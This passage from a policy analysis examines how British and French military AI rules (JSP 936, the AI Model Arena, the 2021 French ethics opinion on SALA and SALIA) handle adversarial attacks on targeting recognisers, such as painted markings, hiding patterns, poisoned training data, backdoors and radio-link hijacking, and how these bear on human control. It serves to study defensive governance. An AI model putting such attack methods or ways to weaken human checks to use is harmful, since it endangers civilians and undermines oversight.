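
The committee also wanted thresholds for repeating legal reviews of weapons that keep learning after deployment. These reviews, named after Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The government described the reviews as iterative and said another would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon. That wording would not clearly require a new review if an enemy found a new way to trick the weapon, which can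 change how it performs without any update.

Some critics thought the committee too mild. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, found several of the report's recommendations useful but described it as "hardly radical" in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024). The group's *Killing By Code* called the MoD's wording on context-appropriate involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The committee's members did not want to keep autonomy out of British weapons. Lord Houghton, a committee member, told the Lords that the need to preserve human agency was perhaps its most important finding, but that Britain would be "mad not to proceed" with ways to exploit autonomy (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024).

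The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* came from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. The MoD issued the current version of JSP 936 that November, after Labour had taken office, and kept the wording on human control.

### What a reported vulnerability can change

Suppose a drone's recognition software proposes targets to an artillery officer, who approves or refuses each strike. Testers find that a painted marking makes the software classify a civilian lorry as a rocket launcher. An enemy could use the marking to draw British fire onto civilians, so the testers tell the risk owner. JSP 936 allows several responses.

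The report may raise the project's ethical risk rating. Under paragraph 86, the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project, and again when material changes to its scope or outputs suggest that the overall risk has changed. The marking changes only what the MoD knows about the system, not its scope or design. But paragraph 92 requires teams to manage risk throughout the life cycle because hidden risks may emerge later, so a careful team would reassess. It would rate the risk by impact and likelihood together, and that rating determines who must approve the use.

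| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a senior civil servant, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example by the committees that examine military requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The main part of the department concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

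The directive calls for special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and to AI in novel or contentious roles. Teams must refer a project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets AI ethics policy, if its ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. Paragraph 90 does not make clear whether every special-attention project must be referred or only those with a high enough rating.

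Systems with higher ratings therefore go to a more senior decision-maker, who could insist on a second operator or refuse approval. The rating itself does not determine the form of control, so the MoD could approve a system rated "severe" without a real-time supervisor, and a team could constantly supervise one rated "minor".

In response to the report, the team may also change how it divides work between people and the machine. Paragraph 125 requires an analysis of which tasks each performs, across all the system's modes and levels of autonomy. The analysis must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them, and must explain how people help keep the system safe and resilient. In the example, the team could let the recogniser flag vehicles but leave an analyst to decide what kind they are. The directive does not specify when a new weakness makes the existing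 division of work unacceptable.

Where AI supports important or risky decisions, paragraph 180 recommends, but does not require, that a subject expert make additional checks on its output. An expert who looks at the drone's picture may recognise an ordinary lorry with an odd marking, but one who sees only the label "rocket launcher" and a map reference has nothing to check the label against. Paragraph 42 is relevant because it recommends, also without requiring, that teams identify alternative sources of information when an AI system gives advice to an operator.

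Paragraph 58 provides the most direct way for a new threat to prompt a review of human control. If the context of use changes, the team must re-examine how people exert control and check that the lines of responsibility are still clear. JSP 936 does not specify whether the discovery of an attack counts as a change of context. In its reply to the Lords, the Ministry of Defence listed the "nature of possible threats" among the contextual factors that shape human involvement. On that reading, evidence that the enemy has started painting lorries would trigger a re-examination. A laboratory result would be less certain to do so before anyone had seen the marking in the field. The re-examination could also leave human control unchanged.

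Under paragraph 91, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to halt development or deployment safely when ethical risks are unacceptable, which covers severe harm already happening, significant harm that is imminent, and catastrophic risk. If teams find an operational system behaving outside acceptable bounds, they must also take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. These requirements would probably apply to a weakness that an enemy is exploiting, but might not apply to one that testers have found in a system not yet used on a mission, unless they judged the possible harm catastrophic.

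The MoD may also decide against using AI, and paragraph 206 requires this when the uncertainty in assuring a system is too great. Under paragraph 28, teams should choose between AI and existing technology, and should record their reasons and have them agreed for any AI component rated major or above. In the example, the risk owner might conclude that an analyst with a good camera would do the job more safely.

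None of these paragraphs specifies what level of human control a given test result requires. If the marking fooled the recogniser in 40 per cent of trials, the team would find nothing in the directive to indicate whether it needed one approving officer, two officers or an independent sensor. It would have to use its own judgement, as it would if the figure were 4 per cent.

### Human checks and residual risk

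The approval table's wording creates a weakness that the MoD does not discuss. Paragraph 88 bases the level of approval on residual risk, which it defines as the severity of a risk if controls and mitigations are "in place and working as intended". Human approval of each strike is an obvious mitigation. If the team assumes the officer will catch nearly every false target, the residual risk falls, and the decision may go to a less senior person.

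Let *q* be the probability that an attack produces a false target, and *c* the probability that the officer catches it. The probability that the false target gets past both is:

$$r = q(1-c)$$

If *q* is 0.4 and the team expects the officer to catch 95 per cent of false targets, *r* is 0.02. If the officer actually catches half, *r* is 0.2. The definition makes it easy for the team to use the intended catch rate. Without a trial in which officers face manipulated inputs, nobody knows how far that is from the actual rate. For an attack that hides a vehicle, *c* is zero, because the officer has no proposal to question.

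The reasoning is partly circular, because if a team assumes the human check is adequate, the case may not reach the senior officials who are well placed to question that. *Human in the loop (HITL)*, from LASR, a British laboratory for AI security research, calls such checks a "sticking plaster" for AI security in defence. It finds them easier to apply in the low-risk office tasks where many early defence applications of AI began.

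Residual risk is still a reasonable basis for approval. If the MoD ignored mitigations, it would send many well-controlled projects to its most senior officials, who would have less time for the dangerous ones. Other parts of the directive limit the problem. Risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate, senior leaders must keep evidence for their decisions on ethical risk, and each main part of the department must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance that auditors can check. The special attention that kinetic applications must receive may also send weapons to a higher level for approval. However, a surveillance tool that supplies targets to a separate weapon might not count as kinetic, even though its errors could be just as deadly.

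A project could reduce the weakness by rating the risk twice, with and without the human check, though JSP 936 does not require the second rating. A large gap between the ratings would show that safety depends heavily on one person's performance, and would justify testing that performance under attack.

### Tailoring and trade-offs

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts in paragraph 17 of its directive that some AI applications may be unable to comply with some requirements. Under paragraph 18, a team that needs to depart from a requirement must assess the added risk and manage it through the same process that produces the ethical risk rating. The ministry therefore allows tailoring only when compliance is impossible, not when it is merely inconvenient. But it does not list any requirements that teams may never tailor, and it does not expressly exempt the duties to analyse the division of tasks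 and re-examine human control from tailoring.

A team that tailors a requirement can also understate the residual risk. Suppose that a supplier cannot account for all the images it used to train a recogniser. The team cannot then assure the data's provenance, so it tailors that requirement and promises that an officer will approve every strike. If the team counts this promise as a working mitigation, the risk rating may not rise. But the unverified data could have created a backdoor that makes the recogniser miss tanks that carry a particular mark, and approving strikes would not reveal those tanks. The directive does not describe or endorse this arrangement, but its wording does not rule it out.

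Paragraph 93 says that ethical risks may sometimes require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, and that the Responsible AI Senior Officer must ensure the risks of those trade-offs are identified and managed. For example, a commander might know that a second analyst would catch most painted lorries but would take three minutes, by which time real rocket launchers would have moved. The paragraph does not specify how much delay would justify dropping the check.

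Tailoring an internal directive cannot alter the law, and the Ministry of Defence (MoD) told the Lords that the requirement of lawful and ethical effect is "immutable". Footnote 7 also requires human involvement to "always" achieve meaningful control over an autonomous system. A team therefore cannot use tailoring to remove people from control altogether, but it has more freedom to reduce what they do, because the MoD has set no minimum for their involvement.

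### The case for judging control by context

The best argument for the British approach is that the same form of control can be useful in one place and harmful in another. The Ministry of Defence told the Lords that a battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than would be appropriate in a complex city. A decoy that fools a ship's defences on the open sea may make the ship waste an interceptor, while one that fools a weapon in a crowded street may cause it to kill people nearby.

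Different attacks also require different controls. An approving officer may save the painted lorry, but finding a hidden vehicle requires a second sensor. Fixed rules may have wider merits, but a rule that added another human approval for every weakness could slow the forces down without protecting them.

The government's reply adds that people exercise control in several layers. Before a mission, they test the system and train its operators. During the mission, they set its parameters and monitor its performance, and afterwards they investigate and update it. Human control can therefore continue after an operator misses a manipulated image, because an investigator may discover the manipulation and commanders can change the next mission. These later checks are valuable over a campaign, but they come too late for anyone killed in the first mistaken strike.

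These are strong reasons for not prescribing one level of control, but how the chosen control relates to an attack still needs to be explained. The principle of responsibility in the Ministry of Defence's 2022 paper already calls for a clear account of the means of human control and of its "nature and limitations". A project could satisfy this principle by listing, for each known attack, the human check that should still work and the evidence that it does.

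## How the UK rules work in practice

JSP 936 leaves project teams to decide which attacks to try and how a bad result should change human control, so much depends on the people and tools that support those teams. In the cover note to the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), officials promised additional guidance and practical advice. The MoD now has a handbook, a risk toolkit, a network of senior officers who oversee compliance, and a platform called the AI Model Arena, where suppliers' models compete. Only the Arena clearly involves testing models against attack, and this happens while the MoD is choosing suppliers, before the fuller tests that precede deployment.

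### The senior officers' first report

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements by the Responsible AI Senior Officers of 17 organisations, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. The officers assessed their own organisations but had to hold auditable evidence for what they wrote. The MoD concluded that its adoption of responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI. The biggest difficulty in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. Work to turn general policy into instructions for particular uses was also unfinished.

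The MoD does not list attacks on AI among the difficulties. It recommends including cyber specialists in development teams and aligning purchases with its Secure by Design principles, but it does not report how many systems anyone has tried to fool, or what happened afterwards. It treats good teamwork between people and machines as a condition of success and reports no problems with it. Such tests may still be happening, since the report is a public summary of how well organisations are set up, and the MoD has good reason to keep particular weaknesses secret. But it could publish how many projects have undergone adversarial testing, which would not help an enemy much.

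The staff shortage probably affects adversarial testing more than most other work. A team without a specialist can photograph lorries in the rain and write a threat analysis that mentions camouflage, but testing whether a printed pattern defeats its recogniser requires someone who can design the pattern.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the senior officers are not developers, testers or certifiers, and most risks stay at local level unless the official running a project escalates them. If testers found an effective adversarial pattern, the senior officer would be responsible for making sure there was a way to report it, and others would judge how serious it was.

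Some organisations have also appointed Responsible AI Officers at working level, who report AI incidents and have a clear route to the senior officer. The MoD compares them to the people who run safety and mishap programmes. Such an officer could help detect an enemy who is deceiving a system in the field. Three crews might each dismiss a missed vehicle as bad luck, but someone who saw all three reports might suspect deception. The MoD does not explain whether suspected deception counts as an "incident".

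The report ends with a promise to carry out its recommendations, but the published version has no section that sets them out.

### The Handbook and the risk toolkit

The Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook* is a guide for people who develop or supply military AI. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a briefing from the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook follows a system through its life and treats assurance as a cycle that teams must repeat. It contains checklists, a map of who should escalate what to whom, and templates for model cards and system cards. A model card is a short document on one model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A system card covers the whole system in which the model works, including its environment.

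Teams could use these records to tell later projects about a weakness. Suppose testers find that a printed sheet hides lorries from a recogniser, and the team adds a thermal camera to compensate. The weakness belongs on the model card and the camera on the system card. If a second team later puts the same recogniser on a cheaper drone with no thermal camera, it should learn from the model card that the recogniser is no longer protected against this weakness. But the cards can cover only attacks that someone has tried. Whittaker mentions no adversarial tests among the Handbook's contents, and reports that its material on law, ethics and governance was still in development. Advice on how a known weakness should affect human control might well belong there.

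Part 2 of JSP 936 is a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. The Ministry of Defence (MoD) says it helps teams judge whether ethical considerations create new risks and how they raise or lower familiar ones, such as those to health and safety, finances or reputation. The toolkit is unpublished, and suppliers have to request it from their contacts in the MoD or its science laboratory. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a successful attack raises a project's risk rating, or whether a team setting that rating may assume that an operator will catch the resulting errors.

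### What the AI Model Arena measures

The Defence AI Centre developed the AI Model Arena with a government investment fund for national security and Advai, a British company that tests AI. The Arena builds on earlier work for the Royal Navy, in which the Ministry of Defence (MoD) first ran independent side-by-side tests of models from several suppliers. The MoD's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, a November 2025 announcement, promised a pilot platform that could assess up to 100 models at once, and Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* dates its opening to March 2026.

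The MoD says the Arena assesses performance, reliability, robustness and security, but does not define them. *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), Advai's own account, defines the last three by the conditions under which a model has to behave consistently: normal conditions for reliability, "edge" conditions for robustness, and adversarial conditions for security. A vehicle recogniser might be tested for reliability on clear photographs, for robustness on photographs of lorries half buried in snow, and for security on photographs of lorries covered in a pattern optimised to fool it.

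This division matches the one in JSP 936, so a buyer worried about printed patterns should look at a model's security score. Fawcett adds that the tests include attempts to deceive or disrupt the model and are meant to reveal how it fails, which goes further than JSP 936 Part 1 expressly requires. However, he is describing his own company's product and does not name the attacks or say how strong they are.

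The Arena puts every model through identical tests. This is a fair way to compare how models cope with snow, but it can mislead about how well they resist attacks. If testers design a pattern against supplier A's recogniser and use it in everyone's test pictures, A's recogniser might find 40 per cent of the lorries and B's 85 per cent. B's would look far more secure, even though a pattern designed against it might have cut its score to 30 per cent. To compare the two fairly, the testers would need to spend the same effort attacking each model separately. Neither Fawcett nor the MoD explains whether the Arena does this.

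The result also depends on how much access the testers have to the models, which suppliers submit through a common software interface. If the testers can only send in pictures and see the outputs, they cannot use the method of Woo and Lee, which relied on full knowledge of the detector. They would have to search by trial and error or reuse patterns that work against similar models. An enemy who recovered a crashed drone might be able to extract the model and attack it more effectively than the testers did.

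Suppliers' results appear on live leaderboards, and a buyer who ranked suppliers by average score could choose badly. For example, a model that scores 95 for reliability, 90 for robustness and 20 for security averages 68.3, while one that scores 70, 68 and 65 averages 67.7. The second model would rank lower but be much safer to use against a capable enemy. A minimum score for security would prevent this, but the MoD's announcement does not include one.

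These limits would matter less if the Arena were only a first filter, and the Ministry of Defence says it comes before the "more comprehensive testing" that precedes deployment. But in the same announcement, the ministry predicts that the approach will eventually provide the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time. That is doubtful for attacks, because the Arena tests models, while a fielded system also has cameras, radio links and a crew. Neither account of the Arena suggests that it measures how often operators notice that a model has been fooled, and many human checks depend on that rate.

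In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence opened a competition on a problem close to the one Woo and Lee studied. Its tender notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, invites suppliers to show how well their models detect military objects from autonomous drones, which will operate over land in a swarm. The first stage was to last less than four weeks. The second was to last about two and a half weeks and give suppliers more representative data and closer contact with military users. A third is due in early 2027.

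In the notice's summary, the MoD asks for "strong model performance" but gives no criteria for robustness or security. Such criteria may still exist, because the MoD promised to explain the evaluation at a session for suppliers. It also intends to improve the models with feedback from live exercises. Those exercises would be a good opportunity to put nets, decoys and printed sheets on real vehicles and find out what the drones miss before the MoD commits to a supplier.

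### Independent assessments

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, examines the market for AI assurance in defence, national security and policing. It draws on published guidance and 15 interviews with government representatives and suppliers. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses technology in general, but described its AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". One said that people in defence value assurance less than "running toward delivery", but an interviewee from national security thought that their own sector generally did assurance well, after building up its own staff and methods over five years.

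In their main findings, Karner and colleagues attribute the weak market to skills shortages, unclear guidance, lack of funding, slow procurement and barriers to sharing information, among other things. These findings do not include adversarial testing or human-AI interaction. Their absence is only weak evidence that either is going well, because Karner and colleagues asked why organisations do not buy and sell more assurance, and they spread a small number of interviews over three sectors.

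Some of the obstacles they found would still make adversarial testing harder. Defence lacks the staff to do all its own assurance, so it relies on outside companies, but secrecy makes it hard to tell them what it needs or to give them data. A contractor would struggle to design a realistic attack on a recognition system without knowing which sensor it uses and which enemy it will face. Interviewees also complained that some organisations had not mapped their levels of risk well enough to know how much assurance a system needed.

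One interviewee proposed that the government set the criteria and thresholds, contractors gather the evidence, and the government then validate the system through its own tests or a third party's. Under this proposal, the MoD would have to write down the thresholds that JSP 936 leaves to each project. The proposal would also reduce the risk of a supplier choosing easy attacks, provided the validation tests included new ones.

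Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the directive, JSP 936, in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026). They interpreted its requirements one by one in a structured review and grouped the practical problems into eight areas. These include human-AI interaction, ethics, and the adequacy of evidence and argument, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The summary does not list all eight areas or mention adversarial testing, so it is unclear whether Cockburn and Farrow counted that as a separate difficulty. They concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. A review of this kind can show where the text is hard to apply, but finding out how often teams fail to apply it would require access to real projects.

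### Contracts, speed and the next version

Most of the MoD's suppliers are outside its direct authority, so the directive applies to them through contracts. Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that AI bought from companies must meet the same standards as AI developed inside the MoD (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). The same month, the senior officers' report recorded a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms. A supplier whose contract does not mention adversarial tests has little reason to pay for them, or to let the MoD run its own.

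Contracts also have to cover what happens after delivery. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, for instance because adversaries have adapted. The MoD still buys AI through a process designed for physical equipment, which relies heavily on a test before acceptance. A tank's armour does not get thinner when the enemy learns about it, but a recogniser can become much less useful as soon as the enemy finds a pattern that fools it. The MoD would need contracts that let it repeat the attacks throughout their term and oblige the supplier to respond to the results.

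JSP 936 was due for review within two years of November 2024. No revised version appears to have followed, and V1.1 seems to remain in force. In June 2026, in a letter to all staff titled *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the Ministry of Defence's leaders promised a new strategic approach to AI and further work on the legal and ethical framework. They also plan to explore, with Britain's AI Security Institute, tools that can rapidly evaluate any model from any supplier for any task. Such tools could make it practical to repeat test attacks after every update. The letter does not mention JSP 936, and its list of actions does not require testing systems against an adversary.

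The letter's main message is that Britain should adopt AI faster than its adversaries, and it asks staff to be bold and move away from scepticism. This is a serious argument, since delay can also lead to deaths in a war, and Ukraine's experience suggests that armed forces have to adapt quickly. But faster adoption leaves less time for the slow work of finding unusual weaknesses. In November 2026 RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a study of the MoD's plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, recommended balancing assurance with operational pace. It also called for tests of the connected system at realistic scale, and for action on skills shortages in the organisations that design, assure and operate it. Once many units share the same data, a decoy that fools one drone could mislead all the units that use its data.

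Britain will soon have better material for such tests. Under an agreement of August 2026, it can train military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). Pictures from the front probably show decoys and camouflage that real soldiers have used, which a British test range could not easily reproduce. But Russia has partly arranged the scenes in these pictures, so analysts who label a decoy as a tank would teach the model the same mistake. Cole and Wilkinson want the government to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it implements its policies. They warn that rapid investment without such safeguards may undermine the security it is supposed to provide.

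## France: the 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons

France has renounced fully autonomous weapons, and in 2021 its defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, proposed a definition of them. The British government refuses to define them and judges human control by context. The French committee also defined the partly autonomous weapons that France may keep, and that definition includes protection against hostile takeover. A successful test attack on such a weapon could therefore raise doubts about whether it is acceptable at all, as well as how closely people should supervise it.

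### The committee and its opinion

Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, launched the committee in January 2020 and on the same day asked it for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. Its president, Bernard Pêcheur, is a former section president of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. He still led the committee in December 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025). The other members included two retired generals who had held top commands, a neurologist, a historian, an aerospace research engineer, serving officers and ministry officials. In *Discours de Florence Parly, ministre des Armées, sur l'intelligence artificielle de défense* (2021), Parly called the committee independent, although she had appointed all 18 members and several of them worked for her ministry.

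The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (29 April 2021) contains six principles and 25 recommendations. To write it, the committee studied French and international law, read published work and questioned experts. It chose to give political and military leaders a framework for judging any design rather than assess weapons case by case, so the opinion reports no tests and sets no pass marks.

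The members also left out remotely operated weapons, soldiers' digital equipment and non-lethal decision aids. The opinion does not cover recognition software that proposes targets to an artillery officer, because the officer makes the critical decision. It covers the same software when a drone uses it to choose and strike targets, although the same painted marking might fool the software in both cases.

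The committee can only advise. In its sixth recommendation, it calls it "imperative" that commanders set limits for each mission, but this would bind them only if the minister or the armed forces turned it into doctrine or orders.

### SALA and SALIA

A SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*) is a lethal weapon whose programming allows it to change its own rules of operation, especially those for attacking targets, beyond the framework of use that commanders have set. It can then compute a decision to act without commanders assessing the situation.

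Commanders must assess the situation themselves before they assign a SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*) critical tasks, such as identifying, classifying, intercepting or attacking a target, and must limit those tasks in space and time. The weapon must also have technical guarantees or intrinsic features that prevent flaws and takeovers and stop commanders from abandoning their duties to assess the situation and report on it.

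Under the French opinion, a weapon can remain under human command without a human approving each shot. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search one valley for 20 minutes and allows it to strike any rocket launcher it identifies without further approval. The drone can be a SALIA because the commander judged the situation and set the limits. It would be a SALA if its software could conclude that the launchers had moved and extend the mission to the next valley.

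Machine learning makes the distinction between a SALIA and a SALA less clear. The committee accepts that a SALIA may carry learning software that can change its rules, or those of another SALIA, during a mission. The distinction then depends on whether the changes stay within the framework.

In its principles, the committee treats human responsibility for these weapons as absolute and rejects SALA. It supports research on autonomy, partly so that French forces can counter an enemy's SALA. It insists that rejecting SALA should not mean rejecting SALIA, as long as human command keeps its role. It expects SALIA to bring speed, precision and endurance, and to protect soldiers from dangerous tasks.

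### The reasons for renouncing SALA

The committee gives four reasons for the renunciation. The first is that a weapon that rewrites its own orders would break the chain of command. It would also conflict with the constitutional principle of "free disposal of the armed forces", which keeps decisions on the use of force with the president and government.

Another reason is that nothing would ensure that a SALA complied with humanitarian law. The committee gives the example of a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and a child's face. The right decision depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals in the surroundings, and even soldiers do not always resolve such cases the same way. Lastly, SALA would violate a military ethic of honour, dignity, controlled force and humanity. The committee fears that letting a machine decide to open fire could cause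 a crisis of identity or cohesion in the armed forces.

None of these reasons depends on vulnerability to attack, so a SALA that no enemy could hack would be just as unacceptable. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale before the opinion, a deputy had cited the danger that enemies might hack or divert autonomous weapons as one objection to them. The committee also addressed that danger, but as a problem for the weapons that France intends to use.

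### Deception, poisoning and "détournement"

The opinion devotes three paragraphs to digital vulnerabilities. The committee warns that states and other groups are acquiring cyber capabilities that could let them take control of a weapon or alter its integrity, and so change how it selects targets. It adds that this could be easier if no human has final control over opening fire. Machine learning brings further weaknesses, which the committee says can be attacked by poisoning the training data, inserting backdoors, or using deception.

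The list covers most of the attacks on recognition systems that Vassilev and colleagues classify, but the committee presents them all as forms of computer attack. A printed sheet on a lorry deceives a drone without touching its software or network. The French word for deception, *leurrage*, also covers ordinary decoys, so it could include the sheet, but the committee's sentence is about hackers. In *Deus ex machina*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, de Rochegonde (2022) describes a threat between physical deception and hacking. She warns that cyber and electronic warfare are converging, because an attacker can use electromagnetic signals to send hostile data into a weapon.

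The most important term in the definition of a SALIA is *détournement*, which can mean diversion, hijacking or misuse. The official translation, the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), renders it as "misuse" in the definition and as "diversion" in the passages on cyberattack. "Misuse" suggests a mistake or abuse by the weapon's own users, and the translation also uses it for a different French phrase, in a paragraph warning that inappropriate use of any weapon is always possible. A reader of the English text could conclude that a SALIA must prevent something the committee thinks is always possible. The French text is clearer because it uses *détournement* for an enemy's takeover of a weapon by computer attack.

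Under principle P5, the line between SALA and SALIA must rest on technical or organisational guarantees as well as on people using the system properly. These guarantees may include devices, qualification (formal proof that a system meets its requirements), certification or features of the design. The committee's stated reason is that French commanders might sometimes gain an advantage by letting a weapon exceed its specification, and it did not want the distinction to depend on their restraint. But the guarantees must also prevent "any flaw" and "any diversion", which covers an enemy's actions.

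The opinion is not entirely consistent in how it treats vulnerability to cyberattack. Its summary lists this vulnerability among the risks to balance against the benefits of SALIA, while its definition makes protection from takeover a condition of being a SALIA. The summary therefore lets a large enough benefit outweigh the vulnerability, which the definition does not allow. A project manager could cite the summary to keep a vulnerable weapon that a lawyer could try to stop by citing the definition.

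### If a SALIA is easy to divert

Applied to an armed drone, the definition covers some attacks more clearly than others.

| Attack | Effect on the drone | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy seizes the radio link and sends new targets | It leaves the commander's framework | Yes, as a *détournement* |
| Poisoned training data makes it classify ambulances as tanks | It stays in its area, but the enemy has changed how it selects targets | Probably, since the committee names poisoning and altered targeting |
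| A painted marking makes a civilian lorry look like a rocket launcher | It obeys its orders and strikes the wrong vehicle | Unclear; the weakness may count as a flaw |
| A printed sheet hides a tank | It obeys its orders and misses the tank | Unclear, for the same reason |

Suppose testers can reliably seize the drone's radio link. Read literally, P5 would disqualify the drone, but it would also disqualify every other weapon, because no engineer can prevent "any" flaw. P5 is more workable if read as requiring safeguards that are good enough for the weapon's task. A drone that testers can reliably hijack fails even that standard, so it no longer meets the definition of a SALIA.

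A drone that an intruder causes to exceed its framework does not become a SALA, because a SALA's own programming allows it to do so. The drone fits neither category's definition. However, P5 uses the guarantees to separate the two categories, which suggests that a weapon without them belongs with the SALA.

Both readings lead to the same practical result. The committee says nobody should consider designing or using a SALIA unless all the guarantees of proper use are in place. It groups these under command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence, and confidence includes control over the weapon's hardware and software. France should therefore keep the drone out of service until engineers have fixed the link or the forces have found another effective safeguard.

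Requiring an officer to approve every strike might be a sensible way to limit the harm from a hijacking. But it would not undo any poisoning of the drone's recogniser, and the recogniser could then count as a decision aid, which the opinion does not cover. In that case, the project would no longer have to satisfy the conditions for a SALIA.

### Who would decide

The committee does not say who classifies a weapon or who reclassifies it after a bad test. According to a footnote, though, the head of each armed service decides whether a weapon enters service, after consulting the chief of the defence staff. The head of the army could therefore refuse a drone that testers had hijacked. The committee also recommends formally mapping who is responsible for defining, designing, qualifying and using each SALIA. That map could assign the duty to report a bad test result.

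The opinion is less clear about who must respond to a weakness once the weapon is in service. Only the chain of command may change a mission's objectives or cancel it, so a commander who learned of an attack on the weapon could stop that mission. Commanders also define the degree of human control for each weapon and context, much as in Britain. But the opinion does not require them to tighten control when someone finds a weakness, and it makes nobody responsible for withdrawing the weapon from the whole force.

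A legal review might not fill this gap. France reviews a weapon again during its service life if obsolescence or changes to the weapon or its doctrine alter its functions enough to put the earlier legal opinion in doubt. As in Britain, an enemy's discovery of a new way to trick the weapon would not clearly trigger another review.

### The recommendations on control

None of the 25 recommendations mentions cyberattack, poisoning or deception, but several would still limit the harm they cause. The most useful is R6, on the framework of use, which requires commanders to set the objective, limits of place and time, constraints and rules of engagement for every mission. A SALIA must never be in service without such a framework, or be able to depart from it unless the chain of command intervenes. If a marking makes a drone mistake lorries for launchers, a framework that excludes roads and villages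 will protect many of the lorries. However, like the MoD, the committee does not ask for limits that would still hold after an attack on the weapon itself.

R7 requires that the chain of command be alerted and explicitly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation. This helps defend against an enemy who uses decoys to create a false emergency. If a drone is permitted to operate only in one valley and 30 fake launchers appear just outside it, the drone cannot follow them without approval. The decoys may still fool the commander, and R7 does not require a second source of information before approval.

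Under R9, the ministry should define the conditions in which a SALIA may learn during a mission and use the results to compute new tasks. The committee worried that uncontrolled learning could produce unexpected behaviour outside the framework. It preferred additional learning to take place later, so that people can validate the data and keep control of changes to the system. Delayed learning would also help against poisoning. An enemy could corrupt some of the training data of a drone that learns in flight by placing decoys where the drone will see them, without access to a contractor's files. A delay gives analysts a chance to spot the decoys, though they might still miss them.

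Two recommendations concern evidence. R13 calls for a process to validate autonomous decision-making, technically and operationally, before a weapon enters service and throughout its life. R18 calls for clear qualification of critical functions, in a form that also supports investigations after an incident. R18 lets commanders change a weapon's mission but requires a controlled technical and operational process for any change to its field of employment, broadly the conditions for which it is qualified. For example, a colonel could send the drone to a different valley, but could not decide alone that a recogniser qualified for open country was ready for use in a city.

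Neither recommendation expressly requires testers to attack the system. A passage on trusted technology comes closest. It cites a proposal to consider a function's possible impact together with its level of supervision, so that AI functions with a high impact and little supervision receive especially thorough qualification. The passage also calls for more detail on cyber vulnerabilities and ways to reduce them. This is the opinion's clearest link between evidence and human control, since functions need more proof when people supervise them less. The committee does not add the natural counterpart, that a function with a known weakness needs more supervision.

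In R4, the committee calls for systematic assessment, from research through to use, of the risk that people lose control of a SALIA and of whether it is acceptable to let a machine use force. It explains that automation makes people worse at detecting errors, lets their attention wander and can lead to blind trust. It also warns against treating the operator as a last resort for every situation the machine cannot handle. A project that responds to every bad test result by adding an operator would ignore that warning. Because R4 covers weapons in use, a newly discovered attack could prompt a fresh assessment, but the committee does not require one.

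R17 calls for mechanisms that guarantee human control, including emergency deactivation where appropriate. The committee's examples include constant communication, tracking the weapon's position, a command to abort or return to base, and self-destruction if the link is lost. An enemy can interfere with each of these. Self-destruction is the riskiest because a jammer could trigger it, though the committee says this mechanism should suit the weapon's speed and environment. Under French joint doctrine, reproduced in an annex, a semi-autonomous system that accidentally loses contact instead follows its last orders, which may be to return or wait.

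Another example, confirming an order by two different means, is a better defence against takeover. If an enemy can forge a radio order one time in ten and a satellite order one time in twenty, it can forge both with probability:

$$0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

That is one time in 200, but only if the two channels fail independently. If they share an encryption key and the enemy has stolen it, the second message adds almost no protection.

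In R19, the committee recommends paying particular attention to national control over the design, production and maintenance of critical functions and software. Its main concern was strategic autonomy, but national control also helps security, because French engineers can inspect a model and its data more easily if a foreign supplier does not own them. They would still need to inspect a French-made model, since a French contractor can also collect doctored photographs from the internet.

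An annex adds questions for the legal review of a new weapon. They cover how the weapon behaves if it loses contact with its command, whether it needs a degraded mode in case it loses a sensor or satellite positioning, and whether it should alert people to anomalies. None covers forged signals that look normal.

### The minister's response

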